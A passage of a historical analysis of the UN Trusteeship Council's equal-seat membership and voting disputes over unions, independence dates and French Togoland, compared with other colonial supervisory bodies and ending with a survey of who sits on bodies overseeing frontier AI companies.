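| Governments should inform the Council before creating or extending a union | 47–3–5 |
| What to do where a government could not give separate information about the trust territory | 43–12–1 |
| Each territory should have its own judicial organisation | 42–10–1 |
| Each territory should have its own legislature, meeting inside it | 42–9–3 |
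| Governments should take account of the inhabitants' wishes before creating a union | 51–1–2 |

The resolution as a whole, 326 (IV), passed by 44 votes to 9, with 1 abstention, on the same afternoon that the paragraph on political plans failed. Wording probably explains part of the difference in votes. The failed paragraph made a direct demand of the administering states, whereas the Cuban delegate, Pérez Cisneros, described the points on unions as a questionnaire for the Council to answer. He said the sponsors had accepted this wording as a compromise.

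Britain used the compromise to limit what it had to do. Its delegate, Fletcher-Cooke, said his government would treat each point as a question for the Council, not as an accepted principle. If anybody invited Britain to submit its plans for advance approval, it would "regretfully decline the invitation". He added that separate legislatures would mean taking Tanganyika out of the East African Central Assembly, which Britain did not intend to do. France had less at stake, because its only union was a customs agreement between the French Cameroons and French Equatorial Africa, but it thought the Assembly should wait for the report of a mission then visiting some of the territories.

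The campaign led the Council's standing committee to examine the unions regularly. But the United Nations' *Article 76*, a survey of practice in the mid-1950s, describes one trust territory that still shared a legislature with the neighbouring colony. The description fits New Guinea and Papua. The Council recommended that this arrangement not interfere with the territory's separate development, and asked the government to keep examining it in the light of resolution 326 (IV). By then the Assembly had been asking for separate legislatures for about six years.

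### The dispute over the Assembly's powers

The administering states argued that the Assembly was going beyond the Charter and the trusteeship agreements. The Belgian delegate, De Bruyne, made the argument most fully in the debate of November 1949. He said that the agreement for Ruanda-Urundi gave Belgium "full powers of legislation, administration and jurisdiction", and that the Council's job was to supervise how Belgium used them. If governments had to submit their plans, he argued, the Council would begin to judge measures before anyone had carried them out, while the government alone stayed responsible for the results. Belgium had never accepted a duty to submit plans, he said, and nobody could add one without its express consent.

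Hood similarly distinguished assessing a government's actions from asking for its intentions. Fletcher-Cooke objected that some of the points on unions contradicted the agreements for the British Cameroons and British Togoland, and that the Assembly was therefore in effect trying to amend those agreements by resolution.

Pérez Cisneros replied by citing Article 85, which puts the Council under the Assembly's authority. He said nobody should be surprised if the Assembly sometimes used that authority.

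This is a good answer to the complaint that the Assembly was prejudging the Council's study, but it doesn't fully answer De Bruyne. Article 85 does not give the Assembly authority over Belgium's day-to-day government of Ruanda-Urundi. The administering states were right that a resolution could not give them new legal duties, but a recommendation created no such duties, and the clauses they cited did not stop the Assembly from making recommendations.

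Article 85 was more awkward for them inside the Council. In August 1956 the Australian delegate, Cutts, opposed a Guatemalan text on Nauru that relied on Assembly resolutions about independence. According to the United Nations' *740th Meeting* (1956), he said that Australia had voted against those resolutions and recognised no formal obligation to inform the Council of its plans. Arenales Catalán of Guatemala replied that the Assembly had nevertheless adopted them, and that it was up to the Council to implement them. If the Council worked under the Assembly's authority, he was right about what it should do. But the Council's members were governments, and the Charter provided no way to make them vote for a request they had opposed in the Assembly.

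The Assembly's authority did bind the administering states on one question, changes to the trusteeship agreements, which needed its approval under Article 85. A government could refuse to set a date for independence or create a legislature, but it could not lawfully end a trusteeship on its own. Britain accepted this in 1954, when it told the Assembly that any change to the agreement for British Togoland would require the consent of both Britain and the Assembly.

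### The campaign for target dates

From 1952 the Assembly tried to get dates for self-government or independence. It left out Somaliland, which already had one. Each resolution followed from the failure of an earlier request:

| Resolution | What had gone wrong | What the Assembly asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 558 (VI), 1952 | Ten territories had no date | Estimates in each government's annual report of the time needed |
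| 752 (VIII), 1953 | The governments had not supplied the estimates | A separate section in the Council's report on steps towards self-government |
| 858 (IX), 1954 | The Council's section had facts but no conclusions, for which it said it had lacked time | Conclusions and recommendations in future reports |
| 946 (X), 1955 | The Council's next report had no separate section at all | A procedure that would let the Council comply fully |

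The Assembly adopted the last of these by 43 votes to 11, with 9 abstentions. In early 1956 the Council considered two draft resolutions in response. The first would have invited the administering states to report as the Assembly had asked, in time for its next session. Two votes on this draft each tied seven to seven, and it failed.

Its supporters argued that dates would make the Council's work easier and give hope to people whose demands were growing more insistent. Opponents doubted that anyone could estimate a date without considering how far a territory had developed, and said that the agreements gave little basis for requiring one. They thought a short statement about dates would reduce schools, health and the economy to a formula, although a country needed these as much as a legislature.

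Somaliland is a problem for this argument. In 1956 Italy thought the new state was unlikely to balance its budget after independence, due in 1960, and estimated that it would need four to five million dollars a year in aid. Somaliland still became independent that year as planned. But Italy had accepted the date in advance, and the other administering states had not accepted one, so the example shows that a fixed date was workable but doesn't show that the other states owed the UN a date.

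The second draft gave instructions only to the Council's own committees and the Secretariat. The committees were to draft conclusions on each territory's progress towards self-government, and the Secretariat was to prepare the separate section for the Assembly. The Council adopted the draft by 10 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, so at least three of the seven administering members supported it. They were willing to let the Council write about progress, and because of the earlier tie they were not asked to state dates themselves. The separate section was little more than an index to the chapters on the individual territories.

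The new procedure led to the three failed texts on Nauru in August 1956. Guatemala's text, which would have carried out an Assembly request by asking Australia for intermediate targets and dates, tied 7 to 7 twice. The American delegate, Sears, explained that he had meant to abstain. He voted against it because abstaining would have let it pass, and he had promised to support a milder Italian text. The Council then removed the last two paragraphs of the Italian text and rejected the rest by 8 votes to 5, with 1 abstention.

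Cutts had a reasonable case on Nauru itself. Australia expected to resettle most of the islanders eventually, though nobody had yet chosen a country, and a date for self-government would have meant little if they were no longer there. He noted that no member of the Council had suggested a date either.

The Council went further for several other territories, recommending that the government set intermediate dates for political, economic, social and educational goals. A mission to East Africa in 1954 had gone further still. With one member dissenting, it estimated that one territory could reach self-government or independence within twenty years and another within twenty-five. These must have been Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi, since Somaliland already had a date. Both administering governments replied that there was not enough evidence for those or any other time limits. Both territories were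 independent by 1962, well before the mission had expected. The campaign may have helped create the pressure for independence, but so did events in Africa that had little to do with the UN, and it is hard to separate their effects.

### Bringing the inhabitants in

In resolution 853 (IX) of 1954, the Assembly recommended that inhabitants of the trust territories take part in the Council's work, partly so that the Council would know what they wanted for their own future. The Council took note of the resolution but adopted no procedure to carry it out. According to the United Nations survey of the later 1950s, the Council continued to hear some petitioners and relied on its visiting missions to learn the main trends of opinion.

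More inhabitants came to the Council in those years, but as members of the administering states' delegations. Somaliland's minister of economic affairs came with the Italians, and three representatives of Western Samoa came with New Zealand. In 1959 the elected council of Nauru asked for a seat in the Australian delegation whenever the Trusteeship Council discussed a mission's report on the island. Australia had no objection in principle to associating a Nauruan with its delegation in some way. The Trusteeship Council had encouraged governments to appoint qualified inhabitants, who gave it first-hand information. But a government was unlikely to choose its strongest local opponents, and its delegates were not free to contradict it.

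The Fourth Committee gave those opponents another way to be heard. It heard representatives of thirteen groups and parties from the two Togolands in 1954, and of ten organisations in 1955. In late 1956 nine people spoke to it about British Togoland alone. Four were from the Togoland Congress, which opposed union with the Gold Coast, and two were from the Convention People's Party, which governed the Gold Coast and supported union. The Committee could grant a hearing by simple majority, and the administering states had far too few votes there to block one.

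Some delegations thought the Committee was repeating the Council's work. When the Committee debated petitions from Togoland in 1950, Argentina's delegate pointed out that the Council had already studied the question and adopted a resolution on it. According to the United Nations record of that meeting, the French delegate also complained that a draft stressed the petitions of one movement, the Unité togolaise, and ignored bodies that were just as representative. His complaint was fair, and later hearings partly met it by including parties from both sides.

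The Unité togolaise was the party of Sylvanus Olympio, who had petitioned the Council in 1947. French police arrested him in 1954, and he lost the right to vote and to stand for election, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *French Togoland (1946-1960)*. After that, the UN was one of the few places where he could publicly oppose the French government.

### What the critics wanted

In 1949 the Soviet Union and the anticolonial states voted together for the paragraph asking for plans, which was defeated. Its 29 supporters included the Soviet Union and four allies, all six Arab members, India, the Philippines and Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow the year before. Latin America split, with eight states in favour, six against and five abstaining. The paragraph would have passed by 35 to 15 if those six had supported it, but if they had only abstained, the vote would have been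 29 to 15, one short of the two-thirds needed.

Another vote that day shows the limits of the alliance, since delegations that wanted faster progress were willing to correct a text in Australia's favour when Australia had the facts right. A draft recommended abolishing whipping immediately in three territories, including New Guinea. Hood said that New Guinea had carried out no such punishment since the war, and asked the Assembly to recommend only that Australia abolish it formally. China, which had written the original wording, agreed with him, as did Egypt and Mexico. The Soviet delegate, Tsarapkin, insisted on a vote. Australia's amendment passed by 43 to 5, with 6 abstentions. The five votes against matched the number that the Soviet Union and its allies had.

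The anticolonial states also disagreed with one another about what self-government should mean. Their clearest dispute concerned British Togoland, which Britain had always run as part of the Gold Coast. In 1954 Britain told the Assembly that this would have to end when the Gold Coast became independent. India proposed asking the inhabitants what they wanted. Other delegations objected that India was thinking only of union with the Gold Coast and ignoring unification of the two Togolands, which the Assembly had supported before. India added that option and others to its text. The Committee rejected a Polish amendment to include French Togoland by 23 votes to 10, and a Philippine amendment for a wider study of both territories' future by 22 to 7. It adopted India's revised draft by 42 votes to 1, with 11 abstentions.

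The same disagreement returned in 1955. India's new draft would have asked voters only about union with the Gold Coast. Liberia's amendment added a second option, continued trusteeship while the territory's future remained open, and passed by 20 votes to 17, with 16 abstentions. With that little support, the amendment would have failed in the plenary on its own, but the plenary adopted it as part of resolution 944 (X) by 42 votes to 7, with 10 abstentions.

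Liberia also wanted to count the results separately in four areas, as a UN mission had recommended, but lost that vote by 15 to 13. In the May 1956 plebiscite, British Togoland as a whole chose union by 93,095 votes to 67,492. The southern districts of Kpandu and Ho, which the mission would have counted together, chose separation by 36,010 to 15,798. Under Liberia's proposal, these districts would have stayed under trusteeship while the north joined Ghana. India seems to have prioritized the quickest route out of colonial rule, whereas Liberia and the Philippines cared more about keeping Togoland's unification possible.

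The Arab states had no single cause in these debates, but they often raised the issue of political freedom in the territories. In 1953 Iraq proposed urging France to allow full freedom of political activity in French Togoland, according to the United Nations report on the Committee's work that year. The Soviet Union usually wanted the strongest text available. It had rejected the trusteeship agreements in 1946, and it had less reason than India or Guatemala to settle for wording that an administering state would accept.

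### French Togoland, 1956 to 1958

All of these differences came up over French Togoland. In resolution 944 (X), the Assembly had recommended that any vote on the territory's future take place under UN supervision, and had asked the Council to study the matter. On 30 July 1956 France presented the Council with a plan to give the territory a new constitution, the Statute, under which it would have its own ministers and a legislature. In a referendum in October, the inhabitants would choose between the Statute, which would end the trusteeship, and staying under trusteeship.

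France asked the Council to send observers to the referendum in French Togoland. Critics objected mainly that voters could not choose independence. They also objected that France had not given the Council the text of the Statute. Haiti's delegate, Dorsinville, pointed out that a UN mission had found the opposition less free in French Togoland than in British Togoland, and that some parties had boycotted the last elections. He wanted the Assembly to decide what to do. The United States would have preferred a choice between independence and self-government within the French Union, but it thought the UN should observe the referendum. At American prompting, France added a clause reserving the UN's final position on the referendum's terms.

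The revised French draft still failed, after two votes of 7 to 7. *The Future of the Togolands*, a chapter in the UN yearbook for 1956, reports that France then announced it would hold the referendum anyway. On 14 August the Council voted 7 to 5, with 2 abstentions, to send the French memorandum to the Assembly with a reference to the records of its debates, but it made no recommendation.

The tie kept the UN from taking part in a referendum that the critics thought unfair, but it was not clearly a success for them. The new clause already protected the UN from having to accept the outcome, and without observers the UN had no independent account of the voting.

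France appointed its own official to run the referendum on 28 October. He reported 313,458 votes for the Statute and 22,320 for continued trusteeship, a majority of 93 per cent. France asked for a special session of the Council and an end to the trusteeship. Six members wanted the Council to examine the evidence and reach its own conclusions first. The other eight voted to pass the question straight to the Fourth Committee. Since the non-administering states had only seven votes, at least one of the eight must have been an administering state.

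In the Committee in January 1957, France had seven votes from administering states and needed many others. It said it might give up its request to end the trusteeship that year if it found the Assembly's resolution acceptable. India proposed sending a commission to examine "the entire situation in the Territory". Canada, Denmark, the Dominican Republic, Liberia, Peru, Thailand and the United States amended India's draft so that the commission would examine the situation resulting from the Statute, and the Assembly would welcome the Statute as a very significant step towards the Charter's aims. The Philippines added a recommendation that the territory elect its legislature by universal adult suffrage as soon as possible.

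The Philippine amendment passed by 36 votes to 24, with 17 abstentions. On a separate vote in the plenary, with everybody voting the same way, it would have needed 48. It stayed in the text, and the Assembly adopted the whole as resolution 1046 (XI) on 23 January by 53 votes to 16, with 7 abstentions. The roll calls can be compared with the one on political plans in 1949:

| Group | Plans for self-government, plenary, 1949 | Togoland draft, Committee, January 1957 | Resolution 1046 (XI), plenary, 1957 |
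|---|---|---|---|
| Administering states | 6 against | 7 for | 7 for |
| Soviet Union and allies | 5 for | 8 abstained | 8 against |
| India | For | Against | Abstained |
| Philippines | For | For | For |
| Arab states | 6 for | 1 for, 7 against, 2 abstained | 1 for, 7 against, 2 abstained |
| Latin American states | 8 for, 6 against, 5 abstained | 19 for | 19 for |
| Liberia | Against | For | For |
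| All votes | 29–21–7 | 52–10–14 | 53–16–7 |

India voted in the Committee against the amended version of its own draft. The Latin American states, divided in 1949, now voted as a bloc with the administering states, and their support made a compromise the safest way to reach a two-thirds majority. African states had no common position. Liberia helped write the compromise and Tunisia voted for it, while Egypt, Libya and Sudan opposed it and Morocco abstained. The Soviet Union had even less influence on the result than in 1949, when the losing side had needed its votes.

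The critics accepted mild wording in exchange for a UN commission in the territory. The Assembly's president named Canada, Denmark, Guatemala, Liberia, the Philippines and Yugoslavia to it. Only Guatemala sat on the Council, and none of the six administered a trust territory, whereas the Council's visiting missions were evenly divided between administering and non-administering states.

The commission spent about five weeks in Togoland and adopted its report unanimously. It found that Togoland's government had considerable autonomy and that France was applying the Statute liberally. But France still controlled defence, foreign affairs, the currency, the courts and the law on public freedoms, among other things, and European officials directed most of the ministries' services. The commission also reported political tension and suggested that elections by universal suffrage would help reduce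 it. It considered the Statute a step towards the aims of trusteeship but found that it had not yet achieved them.

The Council discussed the report in September. The United Nations' *844th Meeting* shows how far apart the members remained on whether self-government or the end of trusteeship should come first. France offered to transfer more powers, but only once the trusteeship had ended. Sir Andrew Cohen of Britain thought this unavoidable, because France could not give up powers for which it was still answerable to the UN. Lobanov, for the Soviet Union, said that France had the order backwards, since a territory had to reach self-government before its trusteeship could end. Guatemala's delegate, Rolz Bennett, warned of an impasse but thought the two sides could overcome it.

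Cohen's argument has some force for defence and foreign affairs but is weaker for elections, which France could allow without giving up any responsibility. The two sides found common ground on elections, and Togoland's own government said it hoped to hold them before 1960. The United Nations text of the Council's report to the Assembly includes the point that elections by universal suffrage might improve the political atmosphere. It also includes the more important point that any later consultation of the people about their future would need the Assembly's full agreement, because the Assembly was one of the two parties to the trusteeship agreement.

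On 29 November 1957 the Assembly adopted a further resolution, 1182 (XII). The United Nations' *The future of Togoland under French administration* (1957) gives the vote as 50 to 1, with 29 abstentions. If the abstaining states had voted against the resolution, it would have failed, because 50 votes to 30 is short of a two-thirds majority. Albania, Bulgaria and Byelorussia, which had opposed the January resolution, abstained.

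The UN supervised elections in the spring of 1958, eighteen months after the referendum, which it had not observed. Its commissioner was Dorsinville, who had argued in 1956 that the Assembly should decide what happened in Togoland. Olympio's party won and he became prime minister. Voters faced a different question in the referendum, so the results are not directly comparable. But the opposition's victory so soon after a 93 per cent vote for the French plan is a good reason to doubt that the referendum had measured opinion well.

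Dorsinville sat at the Council table when the Council discussed French Togoland's future after the elections. Sears introduced a draft resolution from six delegations. According to the United Nations record, he called it one of the two most important the Council had ever considered, along with the one that had set up the machinery for self-determination in British Togoland. French Togoland became independent two years after the elections.

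The Assembly got much further here than it had with target dates or separate legislatures. France could hold a referendum without the UN, but it needed the Assembly's consent to end the trusteeship, and it accepted a commission and supervised elections while seeking it. Australia wanted nothing comparable from the Assembly on Nauru in 1956, so it could decline to give a date.

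## Whether equal seats made supervision better

Critics of French rule in Togoland got more from the General Assembly than from the evenly divided Council. But in 1959 Sydney Bailey counted equal seats among the reasons for the trusteeship system's success.

### Bailey's case for equal seats

*The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* quotes Bailey's argument that neither side could force through a resolution the other found unacceptable, so both adopted "an attitude of moderation, a search for the acceptable compromise". As a further result, Bailey thought, the Council mostly took a technical rather than political approach to its work.

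His argument suits a body that can only recommend, because a government can dismiss a text that only its opponents supported more easily than one that its own partners voted for. A technical approach also made concessions easier. Belgium could agree to train more teachers in Ruanda-Urundi without accepting anyone's view of colonial rule.

Equal seats may also have made administering governments more willing to send reports, answer questions and admit missions, because they knew that the non-administering states could not outvote them. This is probably the best reason to value moderation in a supervisory body that gets most of its information from the governments it supervises, though Bailey does not make this point in the passage quoted.

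His premise was a little too strong, though, because one member's abstention could let a text pass even if the rest of that member's side opposed it. Under equal seats, a side could therefore gain by compromising with its most persuadable opponent, who might have been much easier to satisfy than the government under review.

Not everyone at the time found the Council moderate or technical. In the late 1940s Grantley Adams, a Barbadian politician on the British delegation, warned the Assembly that doctrinaire ideas had begun to spoil the Council's work, and pointed out that the administering states had years of experience with the problems it was judging. Eastern European delegations attacked the Council's report for not going nearly far enough. Compromises usually draw complaints from both sides, so these complaints do not refute Bailey, but they do show that neither side thought the compromises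 were good.

### The case against

The main objection is that equal seats favored keeping a policy over changing it, because a tied vote defeated a criticism and left the administering state free to continue the policy.

Critics also thought the texts that passed were too weak. Angie Brooks of Liberia and the Soviet delegate Fotin both said so in 1963, after the Council dropped target dates from its conclusions on New Guinea. Fotin's comparison with earlier years is useful because the Council's powers and the territory had not changed, but the non-administering members had lost the majority they held in 1961. However, Australia had since decided to create a House of Assembly, which may have led some members to ask for less, and the four non-administering members disagreed among themselves. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a Council with more non-administering members would have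 asked for more.

A third complaint was that the people of the territories had no vote. In a 1949 debate on how to represent the native population, the Chinese delegate Lin Mousheng thought that the Council would gain from learning representatives' views as often as possible. When the Council considered two Assembly resolutions of 1952 on participation by the inhabitants, Rafik Asha of Syria said, according to the United Nations record, that the public in some territories had already begun to take an interest in its political institutions and its future. These are good arguments for hearing the inhabitants but not against equal numbers, because Article 86 gave seats only to UN members, so the inhabitants would have had no vote under any ratio.

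The Mexican delegate, Peón del Valle, objected to equal seats in principle. In December 1963 he told the Fourth Committee that a committee set up by the Assembly should reflect the Assembly's composition. He was speaking about the Committee on Information from Non-Self-Governing Territories, but he described its membership as "paritary, like that of the Trusteeship Council". The UN had more than a hundred members by then, and seven of them held half the seats on the Committee on Information. In his view, equal seats mainly gave a small minority extra votes.

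He also recalled that committees had once been able to submit both majority and minority reports and let the parent body choose between them. The United Nations' *Fourth Committee, 1509th Meeting* (1963) records no reply. This practice would have solved one of the problems that ties caused, since the Assembly would have seen both positions whenever the Council was divided, as it did over Nauru in 1956.

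No delegate or writer named here compared the Council systematically with bodies that had other arrangements. Three such bodies supervised colonial territories between 1920 and the present, and they offer at least a rough test of Bailey's claims:

| Body | Members | Main powers | Cooperation by governing states | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusteeship Council | Governments, in equal numbers where possible | Reports, petitions, missions and recommendations on each territory | All reported and received missions, with limits | Suspended operations in 1994 |
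| Permanent Mandates Commission | Individuals, with a minority from states that held mandates | Examined reports and advised the League's Council, but had no provision for visits | Reported through their own representatives | Ended with the League |
| Committee on Information | Governments, in equal numbers | Examined information on colonies and drew general conclusions | Most took part, but Portugal stayed away | Dissolved in December 1963 |
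| Committee of 24 | Governments, with no equality rule | Heard petitioners and made recommendations on each territory | Britain took part until 1971, and still sent information afterwards | Still meets, with 28 members |

### Experts instead of governments

The League's Council decided in November 1920 to choose the members of the Permanent Mandates Commission on personal merit. It also barred them from holding any office that would make them dependent on their governments, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Permanent Mandates Commission*. The International Labour Organization could send an expert adviser when the commission discussed labour.

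Judge van Wyk later stressed this difference in a separate opinion quoted by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states. He called the commission a body of independent experts and said that the UN had no equivalent, because the Trusteeship Council consisted of government representatives. He was right about the membership of the two bodies, but South Africa had appointed him to the International Court of Justice for the case over South West Africa, and it gained from any argument that UN supervision differed from the League's.

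Independence from a government was not the same as distance from colonial rule. JTA, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, described several of the members in the 1920s:

- Marquis Theodoli of Italy, the chairman, had been under-secretary of state for the colonies.
- Van Rees of the Netherlands, the vice-chairman, had been vice-president of the Council of the Dutch East Indies.
- Sir Frederick Lugard of Britain had been governor-general of Nigeria.
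- Freire d'Andrade of Portugal had been foreign minister.
- Beau of France had been an ambassador.
- Bugge-Wicksell came from Sweden.

Four of these six came from countries without a mandate, so the commission met the requirement that nationals of the mandatory powers be a minority. But only Bugge-Wicksell came from a country without colonies. Separating members by whether their state held a mandate brought in few people who doubted colonial rule. Article 86 likewise separated members by whether they administered trust territories, not by whether they had colonies, but the Assembly partly made up for this by electing states such as India and Iraq.

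The commission is a problem for the last step of Bailey's argument. It had no equal sides, yet some people on the administering side remembered it as technical and complained that the Council had become political. They also thought the Council's outsiders lacked practical experience of governing colonies. If they were right about the commission, its technical approach came from the kind of people who sat on it. Choosing such people also made it less likely that anyone would ask whether a territory needed a foreign administration at all.

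It is much harder to say whether the commission supervised better. It had no missions of its own to check what governments told it, and the League's Council, which it advised, needed unanimity to act. Either limit could therefore explain the mandate system's weakness, regardless of who sat on the commission.

### Equal seats with weaker powers

The Committee on Information is the closest comparison because it also had equal numbers of administering and non-administering governments. It dealt with colonies outside the trusteeship system. Article 73(e) of the Charter required their administering governments to send the UN information on economic, social and educational conditions, and the committee examined the Secretariat's summaries of this information. From 1961 the Assembly also had the committee examine any political information that governments sent.

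In 1963 the administering members of the Committee on Information from Non-Self-Governing Territories were Australia, France, New Zealand, Portugal, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Fourth Committee had elected the other seven: Ecuador, Honduras, Liberia, Mexico, Pakistan, the Philippines and Upper Volta. Equality was easier to maintain because no permanent member of the Security Council had an automatic seat on the non-administering side, and neither the Soviet Union nor China was a member. When the Netherlands withdrew after its agreement with Indonesia on West New Guinea, two elected seats were vacant, and the Fourth Committee kept the two sides equal by filling only one.

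Equal seats did not prevent sharp questioning. On 8 May 1963 Eastman of Liberia complained that Spain had not sent separate figures for each of its African territories or comparable statistics for earlier years. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Two Hundred and Seventy-Sixth Meeting* (1963), he could not reconcile Spain's claims about school growth with its figures, which put secondary enrolment at about 1 per cent of primary enrolment. He also criticised the separation of pupils by race in Britain's African territories, where African families paid for schooling and others did not.

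At an earlier meeting, Liberia had asked whether the people of Spanish Sahara had a right to self-determination. The Spanish delegate replied that the population was nomadic and varied between 4,000 and 24,000, so it would be difficult to consult. He promised to pass the request for clarification to his government. The committee could obtain such answers, but it could not tell Spain what to do. The Philippine delegate said the committee's terms of reference had kept it from making recommendations on individual territories.

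The committee adopted its report for that year unanimously, after some amendments. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Information from Non-Self-Governing Territories* (1963) also records a consensus that the committee's "balanced composition" gave it a special competence to evaluate the information. Both facts support Bailey, since another body with equal seats had reached agreement and its members attributed some of the body's value to that equality. But agreement was easy to reach because the report recommended nothing for any particular territory, which gave governments little reason to vote against it, and dealt with several disputes by printing both positions. For example, it set out Britain's view that it had no duty to report on Southern Rhodesia, and then the reply by Liberia and Pakistan that the Assembly had rejected that view.

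Equal seats did not secure full cooperation either. Portugal left its seat empty and sent no political information on Angola, Mozambique and its other territories, although the Assembly had ruled in 1960 that it had to report on them. France no longer reported on French Somaliland or the Comoros, which it considered self-governing. Both governments denied that these territories fell within the committee's remit, and a guarantee against being outvoted did not settle that dispute.

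For years the Committee on Information from Non-Self-Governing Territories had supporters well beyond the administering states. According to the United Nations record, when the Assembly debated the committee's renewal in 1955, Chile wanted to make it permanent and Poland called renewal essential, despite some reservations about the committee's report. In December 1961 the Assembly renewed it by 77 votes to none. The UN General Assembly's *Question of the renewal of the Committee on Information from Non-Self-Governing-Territories* (1961) lists 16 abstentions, including Australia as well as Albania and Bulgaria.

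In December 1960 the General Assembly adopted its Declaration on the granting of independence to colonial countries and peoples. In 1962 some delegations said that the committee was doing little to carry it out and accused it of becoming "the spokesman of the Administering Powers". Valencia of Ecuador, who reported the charge, rejected it, saying that the committee's reports had given the UN a way to judge each territory's progress.

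Ghana's delegate, Yomekpe, made a more fundamental objection when he introduced a proposal to close the committee in December 1963. Under the Declaration, a lack of economic, social or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. Yomekpe said that those who wanted the committee closed thought any body concerned with such matters contradicted that principle. The objection also applies to Bailey's technical approach. A careful study of schools looks neutral only while members agree that a territory's readiness matters, because if they think independence is due anyway, studying readiness at all favours the administering state.

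Not every non-administering state supported closing the committee. Brooks doubted that its proposed successor, the Committee of 24, could manage the extra work, and she preferred to let the older committee meet once more in 1964. Ecuador praised the older committee's composition but was willing to accept the majority's decision. Australia, which had abstained on renewal two years earlier, now spoke in the committee's favour.

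On 16 December the Assembly dissolved the committee. In the resolution, printed with the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Trusteeship Council* (1963), the Assembly thanked the committee for its "valuable contribution" and gave two reasons for dissolving it, the immediate ending of colonialism and the need to avoid duplication. The resolution did not mention equal seats, although Peón del Valle's objection may have influenced some votes.

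### A committee without an equality rule

The Assembly created the Committee of 24 in November 1961 to examine how governments were applying the Declaration and recommend ways to speed up their progress. Its mandate made independence the standard, so its members had less to argue about than those of the Council, who could disagree over whether a territory was ready. Administering states belonged to the committee, but no rule gave them half the seats.

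The committee was certainly more active. Brooks said it had made recommendations on twenty-six territories in its first two years. It could hear petitioners and invited governments outside the committee to take part when it discussed their territories. The United Nations' *Declaration on Independence for Colonial Countries and Peoples* notes that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States had reservations about these procedures. Australia's delegate pointed out in 1963 that the committee had failed to finish its work for the year, despite producing a report of some 900 pages.

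Britain left the Committee of 24 in January 1971, after nine years. Godber, the minister responsible, said that Britain had played "a full part" since 1962 but had come to doubt whether the committee could help with the remaining territories (Hansard, 1971). The General Assembly had strengthened those doubts in October 1970 by adopting a programme of action that declared colonialism in all its forms a crime. Godber called the programme "thoroughly unrealistic". Equal seats on the committee would not have removed this grievance, because the programme came from the Assembly.

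British diplomats had not decided how far the break should go. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* (1971), one of them, Shaw, told the Americans that Britain would privately say it was prepared to consider joining discussions of its own territories, if invited. He personally thought it should stay out altogether. A United Nations account of 1972 shows that Britain was still sending information on its territories, including political information. Australia, New Zealand and the United States also gave the committee additional information when it discussed their territories. The committee therefore still had Britain's reports after the withdrawal, but no British member to explain and defend Britain's policies in person.

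The committee came closer than the other three bodies to giving colonised peoples a vote, though only after independence. In the 1970s its members included Fiji, Sierra Leone and Tanzania. According to the United Nations' *Special Committee on Decolonization*, the committee still reviews its list of territories every year, hears their representatives and sends out missions.

### How far the comparison can isolate equal seats

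Both UN bodies with equal seats often reached agreement, while the Committee of 24, which had no equality rule, made stronger demands, and Britain eventually left it. Bailey's argument would explain this difference, but so would the timing. The Committee of 24 began work after the Declaration and after many former colonies had joined the UN, when an evenly divided committee would probably have faced demands for immediate independence too. The easier cases were also disappearing from the Committee's list. By 1971, as Godber said, Britain's own decolonisation had reached a stage where only the problems were left.

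Differences in powers cause a similar difficulty. The Committee on Information may have been moderate because it was evenly divided, because it could not make recommendations on single territories, or because neither the Soviet Union nor China was a member in 1963. Evidence from one committee is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The evidence on cooperation is more useful because two cases contradict the expected link between equal seats and cooperation. Portugal boycotted a committee on which administering states had half the seats, while Britain sat for nine years on one where they did not have half. Equal seats were therefore neither enough to bring in a reluctant government nor necessary to keep a willing one. They may still have made some governments more willing to cooperate, but the size of that effect cannot be measured from the four bodies' records.

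Tied votes are the effect that can most confidently be traced to equal seating, since one more non-administering member could have carried a criticism that failed 7–7. But another Council resolution would probably not have changed the administering states' minds. They refused to set target dates even when the Assembly asked for them by large majorities. France gave way on elections in Togoland when it wanted the Assembly's consent to end the trusteeship, and no arrangement of seats could have given the Council's members that kind of leverage.

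## Who sits on bodies that oversee advanced AI

A few companies build the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. Like the administering states, these companies run what others want to supervise and have most of the information about it. Here, a steward is such a company or the state that hosts it. An outsider is a member of an oversight body who does not run the models under review.

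A seat on the Trusteeship Council came with several rights at once. Its holder could vote, read the administering states' reports and question their representatives. AI companies and governments usually give outsiders only some of these rights, so it helps to separate four roles:

- A vote is a share in a decision, such as electing a company's directors or delaying a model's release.
- Access is the ability to see models, test results or internal records.
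- Advice is a recommendation that the company or government can ignore.
- An audit is a check on whether a company's safety controls work as they should, followed by a report.

An outsider with access but no vote may discover a danger and be unable to stop anything. One with a vote but poor access may have to take the company's word that a model is safe. The main arrangements in early December 2026 combined these roles differently:

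| Body | Who chooses the members | Stewards and outsiders | Power over a model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's operating board | The member companies | Stewards only | None |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Five outsiders | Indirect, through the directors it elects |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI | Four people, on a committee of OpenAI's own board | Can delay a release, along with the full board |
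| Partnership on AI's board | The board, with a nominations committee | Nine from companies and nine from elsewhere, on the latest full list | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | 40 individuals, some from the private sector | None |
| White House accord | Each company, for itself | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's directors | None for the auditor; the committee must see that the company fixes problems |

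### A forum of developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit set up in 2023. According to its *Our mission*, only representatives of member companies sit on its operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole, and members' fees fund the work. The Forum's *Membership* lists six members as of mid-2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also have a record of commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. A university or consumer group could meet the last two conditions but not the first, so the rules exclude nearly everyone outside the industry.

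The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes work on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks that companies write to manage the dangers of their most capable models. In each area, the Forum aims to build a shared understanding among companies and others in the field. This could improve safety if competitors adopt one another's better practices, but it gives the Forum no way to stop a member from releasing a model.

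In an earlier version of *Our mission*, the Forum promised that a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field would inform its work. The later description of its governance does not mention this board. It would have let outsiders advise but not vote, since the companies would still have held every seat on the operating board.

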